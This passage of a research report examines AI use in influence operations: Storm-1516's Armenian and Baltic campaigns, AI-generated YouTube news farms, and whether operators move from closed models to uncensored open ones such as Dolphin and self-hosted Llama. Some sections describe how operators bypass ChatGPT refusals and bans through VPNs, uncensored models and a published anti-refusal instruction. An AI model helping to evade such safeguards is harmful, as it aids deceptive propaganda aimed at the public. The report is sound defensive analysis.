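Much of this disagreement arises because Graphika and Recorded Future were describing different kinds of content. Graphika was looking for what AI had changed, which on Storm-1516's sites is mostly filler that hardly anyone sees. Recorded Future's claim is about the fabrications that influencers promote. The name "CopyCop" adds to the confusion, because Recorded Future uses it for the whole operation, while VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, uses it for Dougan's network of websites, which serves several Russian operations.

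The distinction between filler and fabrication is not clear, because one of the "exclusives", about a supposed Russian plan for a massive attack on Ukraine, ended with a leaked note that called the text a "rewrite". Sadek and Fulde-Hardy write that Storm-1516's posts received minimal engagement, but they also cite VIGINUM's finding that the operation had achieved very high visibility. Both can be true if many people see the posts and few react, which is roughly what happened in Armenia.

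### Armenia and the Baltic states

Armenia was Storm-1516's main target in the year to April 2026, according to *All operations on Armenia*, a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank. Armenia was due to hold a parliamentary election in June 2026, and most of the stories attacked its prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examined 45 of Storm-1516's campaigns against Armenia, each built around one false story, and measured the reach of 15 of them on X. Those 15 produced 475 posts with 149.5 million views, about 315,000 per post. A story that Pashinyan was handing over territory got 24 million views.

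This is far more than researchers have reported for Wolf News or *Falsos Amigos*. But the posts got only 175,781 interactions, about one for every 850 views. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, whether or not anybody reads it. The territory story was the most viewed, but it averaged only 434 interactions per post. A rumour that Pashinyan's wife was dating a Muslim man got 7 million views and averaged 751 interactions per post.

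It is also doubtful how much of this reach was organic. DFRLab concluded with moderate confidence that some accounts may have taken money to post the stories. One X user had reportedly told CNN that a pro-Kremlin figure paid $100 per post. At least seven accounts came from a commercial marketing network that Clemson had already found promoting Storm-1516's stories in Hungary. According to gnidaproject's *Disinformation update*, a newsletter that follows Storm-1516, the operation also bought Facebook ads before the Armenian election. Real people may well have seen the paid posts, but the operators got that reach by paying for it rather than by making better content.

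AI seems to have contributed little to the views. Its clearest trace was in Armenian-language articles on three of the websites, which DFRLab suspects were automatically translated from Russian. Isolated Russian words, such as the verb for "stated", appeared in otherwise fluent sentences, and some words had a Russian stem with a correct Armenian ending. But 91% of the posts on X were in English, and only two of the 15 campaigns had any Armenian posts, so better Armenian can't explain an audience of this size. Deepfakes may have mattered more. Recorded Future found a likely example in April 2025, a video of a teenage girl who accused Pashinyan of sexual abuse. DFRLab did not estimate what share of the views went to AI-made videos.

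Some of the operation's productivity doesn't depend on generative AI either. Image files on 18 Armenian-language sites had random names drawn from the same unusual set of characters, which suggests that one custom publishing tool supplied all the sites. On May 13, 2026, the same article and image appeared on 15 of them within 45 minutes. A tool like this can publish a single text on any number of sites, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

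More than half of the stories that DFRLab analysed first appeared in established Turkish media with real readers. Accounts on X then cited "Turkish media reports" as if they were independent confirmation. DFRLab found no technical links between the Turkish outlets and no proof that they knowingly took part. VIGINUM and ISD have described a general shift by Storm-1516 from AI content farms towards placing stories in legitimate foreign outlets. If they are right, the operation is relying less on the part of its work where AI helped most.

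The effect within Armenia is uncertain. Ani Grigoryan, who heads the fact-checking unit at the Armenian outlet CivilNet and worked on DFRLab's investigation, told Taipei Times (2026) that some Armenian outlets had picked up fake stories because they thought real media had published them. But a DFRLab study published that August found Armenian media resilient to Russian-origin content before the vote. Most posts were in English, so the operators were probably more interested in foreigners' opinions of Armenia.

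After the election, Storm-1516 targeted the Baltic states. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes four false stories that accounts linked to the operation started or helped spread between July 30 and August 17. The accounts used copies of reputable outlets' websites and logos, which can be made without generative AI.

### AI news with a large audience

AI-made news can attract a very large audience. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (March 2026) described 26 connected channels in English and Russian with almost 2 million subscribers. Most videos had synthetic voices, and five channels had AI-generated newsreaders similar to those of Wolf News. One channel's video descriptions still contained a model's suggestions for further edits. The channels mixed real news with invented events, such as the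 complete destruction of the Ukrainian port of Mykolaiv.

The total view count may overstate the network's reach because it covers each channel's whole lifetime. The network has been active since the summer of 2025, but some of its channels are much older, and the oldest dates from 2007. DFRLab thinks the owners of the older channels may have converted them into AI content farms in 2025, in which case some of the views are of earlier videos. One channel accounts for more than a billion of the views. Videos with many views can also draw little response. On the channels of Shadow Play, the pro-Chinese YouTube network, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found videos with no comments and others whose comments probably came from fake accounts.

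DFRLab did not connect the channels to any state, and money is the likelier motive. Several of them covered Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer of 2025, switched to covering Ukraine together, and later turned to Iran, as someone seeking the most clicks would. Such channels are also an established business. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) found 42 AI-made channels posing as Canadian news sources, amid a boom in faceless channels that earn money from low-effort videos. Advertisements ran on the war videos too, but DFRLab could not determine whether the owners received any of the revenue, so the motive remains unproven.

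## Do open models let operators escape the limits on closed ones?

It is easy to assume that open models make the restrictions on closed ones pointless. If OpenAI bans a propagandist, the propagandist can download a model that nobody can take away. But this argument combines four claims, which need different evidence:

- Operators can run campaigns on open models.
- Some operators have done so.
- They switched because of the restrictions on closed models.
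- The switch made their campaigns stronger.

Operators can use open models instead. Goldstein and colleagues warned in 2023 that limits on closed models would work only while open ones were clearly worse. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that by December 2026 the best open model was only about three months behind the best closed one. Operators can write propaganda with a much weaker model. GPT-3, from 2020, already wrote articles that were nearly as persuasive as real propaganda. The largest open models need expensive hardware, but small ones run on a good home computer.

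However, some companies rent out access to open models, and an operator who uses one of these services is still visible to the company that runs it.

### A network that changed models

*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes the clearest example of a switch from closed to open models, though the campaign was probably not run by a state. It involved at least 686 X accounts that had posted more than 130,000 replies to real users since January 2024. The accounts posed as American conservatives and mostly praised Republican candidates or attacked Democratic ones. They also chatted about sport, probably as camouflage.

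On May 7, 2024, one of the network's accounts replied to Senator Sherrod Brown with the words "I'm an AI language model trained by OpenAI". From June, posts often carried the signature of Dolphin, an uncensored model. Some also contained fragments of an instruction that Dolphin's creator had published to make refusals even rarer. This is strong evidence that the network used Dolphin. There is much weaker evidence that it used an OpenAI model, because only one reply mentioned OpenAI and open models trained on ChatGPT's output sometimes produce such statements too, so the network may never have used a closed model.

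Linvill and Warren thought the operators had chosen Dolphin specifically to avoid the usual ethical guidelines. The published instruction supports this, although the operators may have copied it along with the model. But the accounts were already attacking Democratic senators before June, so their earlier model can't have refused all such work. Dolphin didn't always obey either, since one of the leaked replies was a refusal to write a tweet.

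The network's output rose sharply in mid-June, shortly before a televised debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The new model might have helped, but the operators would probably have wanted more posts around that time whatever model they had. On several days after the debate, the network posted more than 1,000 replies about the presidential race. By mid-September, all its posts together had received only 3,131 likes, about one for every 40 posts, though a typical reply got several dozen views because it appeared under somebody else's post.

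Linvill and Warren doubted that a state ran the network, because it took sides in two Republican primaries and supported a voter identification law in North Carolina. They considered a domestic campaign possible, "if not likely". The case shows that a political operation can use an uncensored model, but it is not evidence of what Russia, China or Iran do.

### Storm-1516's move to Llama

Storm-1516 is the best-documented state-backed operation to use an open model. DC Weekly, the site whose methods Storm-1516 inherited, was apparently using OpenAI's GPT-3 in September 2023. In October 2024 The Washington Post reported that the operators were running an uncensored version of Llama 3, Meta's open model, on their own servers. Recorded Future found further evidence in 2025 and judged that they were very likely hosting uncensored models themselves.

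Much of this evidence comes from John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow who very likely runs the websites. At a round table there in January 2025, he mentioned an uncensored version of Llama and said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to retrain Western models on. In March, a website linked to him showed a login page for Open WebUI, a program for chatting with self-hosted models. In June, he told French television that he didn't rely on commercial AI services. A script visible on screen contained a command to restart Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine.

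Dougan is a propagandist, so his word alone would be weak evidence. The login page and the script are stronger evidence because he had less reason to invent them and they match what he said, but they don't show which model wrote the articles.

Recorded Future tried to identify the model from a leak in February 2025, when a fake American news site published a chatbot's reply. The reply gave the chatbot's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ended, as January 2023. The closest match was an uncensored model based on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, which has a cutoff of March 2023. Recorded Future named the two most popular models of this kind as candidates. It calls the base model Llama 3.1 in that passage and Llama 3 elsewhere. Llama 3 fits better, because both candidates have Llama 3 in their names and Meta's model cards give March 2023 as the cutoff for the 8-billion-parameter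 Llama 3 but December 2023 for Llama 3.1. The identification is still weak, because the dates are two months apart, models often get their own cutoff wrong, and Dougan need not have picked a popular version.

The link to the Russian state is stronger. Recorded Future notes that The Washington Post and the US Treasury both reported that the GRU had paid for the AI servers. In November 2026, hackers published data from Dougan's devices. According to *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (Hock, 2026), the data confirmed that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise had financed his work. The data also included proof of payments for his fake websites, sent by a man whom earlier media reports had placed in a GRU unit. Those documents date from 2022 and 2023, before Meta released Llama 3, so they don't confirm who paid for the servers that ran it.

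It is much less clear that restrictions caused the move. At the round table, Dougan complained about bias, saying that "right now there are no very good models for AI to amplify Russian ...". He wanted to train models "from the Russian perspective", which an open model lets him do even if no one has banned him from a closed one. He was also asking TASS for material, which gave him a reason to exaggerate the problem. Recorded Future cites no ban, and in 2023 the operators' earlier model had added cynicism about NATO on request. Still, refusals probably did bother Dougan, since he used an uncensored version.

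The switch may have made the text worse. Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and Recorded Future thinks this makes it harder for the operators to avoid mistakes. They wanted articles in JSON, a strict format that other software can read, but the model sometimes returned questions about the task instead, and the operators published them. One published reply described the source text as "not entirely clear" and included a request for more context.

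This isn't a proper comparison, however, because DC Weekly leaked notes too, and Recorded Future did not measure how often leaks occurred before and after the switch. A model with 8 billion parameters would also make more mistakes than a larger one, even if nobody had altered it. The operation expanded quickly in 2025, but a closed model could have filled its new websites just as easily.

### Operation Overload's image generator

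Operation Overload is a pro-Russian campaign that impersonates news organisations and sends its fakes to fact-checkers, hoping the fact-checkers will publicise them. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, which summarises research with the nonprofit Reset Tech, describes nearly 600 pieces of false content since September 2024, many AI-generated or deceptively edited. Gilbert's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that the only tool the researchers could identify was Flux, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs.

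The researchers ran the pictures through SightEngine, a detection tool. It gave a 99% likelihood that Flux had made several of them, including some presented as showing Muslim migrants rioting in Berlin and Paris. They then used Flux to make pictures in a very similar style. This is decent evidence, but the value of the 99% score depends on how often SightEngine mistakes another generator's pictures for Flux's.

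Even if the pictures were known to come from Flux, that wouldn't show that the operators had escaped the limits on closed models, because people can use Flux through online services as well as download some versions of it. Black Forest Labs told Gilbert that its safeguards include metadata that marks pictures as AI-generated. The researchers found no metadata in the pictures they reviewed, but anyone can remove it, and social media platforms often do so automatically.

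The researchers counted 230 pieces of content from the campaign between July 2023 and June 2024, and 587 in about eight months from September 2024, more than three times as many per month. They attributed the increase to free consumer AI tools, and they may well be right. But many of the new pieces were videos with cloned voices, and the researchers did not identify the tools used to make them, so a free online service would explain the growth as well as an open model would.

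### Operators who still use ChatGPT

Restrictions on closed models don't seem to reliably drive operators to open ones. Chinese operators have more reason than most to switch, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China and China produces the best open models. Yet OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of users, likely in China, who reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

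One group probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. Its members posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. The other group produced comments and cartoons criticising American tariffs, and one of its users called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters. Most of the posts got little or no visible engagement.

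OpenAI could not determine why the operators had used American AI. They may have wanted better English or a convenient way to make pictures. OpenAI is not neutral, since accounts tied to the tariff campaign had also spread false claims about stolen ChatGPT data. But only OpenAI can see who uses its service, so outsiders have no better source.

Russian operators have also kept using ChatGPT. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026) describes accounts that reached it through VPNs. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that OpenAI exposed a Russian operation in Latin America that October, whose staff used ChatGPT to translate and edit materials and to prepare reports for their superiors.

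OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) provides the best evidence of an operation continuing after a refusal. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Other reports from this user described experiments with open models on local machines, including the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

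So the refusal didn't stop the campaign, but it isn't clear that an open model replaced ChatGPT. The user had already drafted the main elements of the plan, and people could have done the rest. One account that used the campaign's hashtag labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. OpenAI doesn't think its own models made them, so the operators may have used another image generator. The campaign also had almost no audience. By late November, none of the YouTube videos OpenAI examined on one of the campaign's channels had more than four views.

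| Operation | Model | Strength of identification | Link to a state | Evidence that restrictions were the motive | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X reply network, 2024 | Possibly OpenAI's, then Dolphin | Weak for OpenAI, strong for Dolphin | Probably none | Some: an instruction against refusals | Output rose, but a debate was near |
| Storm-1516 | Apparently GPT-3, then uncensored Llama 3 | Strong for self-hosting, weak for the exact version | Strong | Weak: Dougan complained of bias | Garbled output and leaks |
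| Operation Overload | Flux for some pictures | Moderate, with no evidence of self-hosting | Aligned with Russia | None | Output more than tripled, using several tools |
| Campaign against Takaichi | Unknown | Weak: the user mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen in other reports | User linked to Chinese law enforcement | Some: ChatGPT had refused to help plan it | Almost no audience |
| Two Chinese groups, June 2026 | ChatGPT | Very strong: OpenAI's own logs | Likely, but indirect | None: they evaded the country block | Little or no engagement |

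### Why counting cases is misleading

The number of published cases is not good evidence that most operators prefer closed models. A developer can search its logs for misuse of a closed model, but outsiders usually learn of self-hosting only when an operator makes a mistake or talks about it.

Suppose 50 operations use closed models and 50 host their own. If developers catch 40% of the first group and outsiders notice 4% of the second, the public will hear of 20 operations on closed models and two on self-hosted ones. Judging by published cases, closed models would seem ten times as common among operations as self-hosted ones, when both are equally common. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real detection rates.

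The same problem affects trends, because if OpenAI bans an operator who then downloads Qwen, the operator disappears from OpenAI's logs, just as if they had given up. The user's return was the only reason OpenAI learned that the campaign against Takaichi had continued.

Open models probably also look worse than they are because operators whose output contains obvious errors are easier to catch. Linvill and Warren could identify Dolphin because its name kept appearing in posts, and Recorded Future relied partly on garbled articles. The evidence that self-hosting produces poor text may therefore mostly reflect the self-hosters who get caught.

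### Are the limits on closed models worth having?

There is a good case for the view that these limits only move operators to open models. Developers can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. A state-backed operation can afford servers, and for rewriting news it hardly matters if an open model is three months behind the best closed one. A ban may even help operators, because the developer can no longer see what they are doing.

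Refusals also catch less propaganda than one might expect. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying but wrote the comments complaining about electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely make the same complaint. It became part of an influence operation only because the people posting it were lying about who they were, which a model usually can't detect from a request.

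Pictures raise the same difficulty. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) presents early results on preventing child sexual abuse material and sexual images made without a person's consent. Such material is harmful in itself, so a developer can train a model not to produce it. A picture of a burning street, by contrast, becomes harmful only when somebody claims that it shows migrants rioting in Berlin.

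The argument for keeping the limits is that they can help without stopping everyone. Self-hosting costs money, takes some skill and may produce worse text. Many operators evidently find ChatGPT useful enough to put up with VPNs and the risk of a ban, and they reveal a great deal when they use it. The user who wanted to smear Takaichi gave ChatGPT internal reports that described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. OpenAI could then match some of those claims to real posts. OpenAI also learned from these reports about the alleged use of two open models, DeepSeek and Qwen.

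The argument from detection seems stronger than the argument from cost. OpenAI has clearly used its logs to expose operations, but none of the cases above shows that a refusal or ban ended one. Developers therefore face an awkward trade-off, because stricter refusals could drive away the users whose logs are most revealing.

Both views may exaggerate the importance of the model, because the main constraint is distribution. In one Russian operation that used ChatGPT, some posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The choice of model can't explain that difference, which OpenAI attributed mainly to the popularity of the accounts. OpenAI has an interest in concluding that its product was not decisive, but Storm-1516 too depends on influencers for its reach. If distribution is the main constraint, removing accounts matters more than restricting models.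 According to Gilbert, Operation Overload's videos got 3 million views from 13 TikTok accounts before TikTok intervened. Bluesky suspended 65% of the campaign's fake accounts, while the researchers said X had taken "minimal action".

But AI can also help with distribution. The group that posted about data centres asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. It also had ChatGPT edit a report on how to build trustworthy Facebook personas and avoid detection. If AI agents become good at building an audience over months, the choice of model will matter more, and operators will be able to run those agents on open models without a developer watching.
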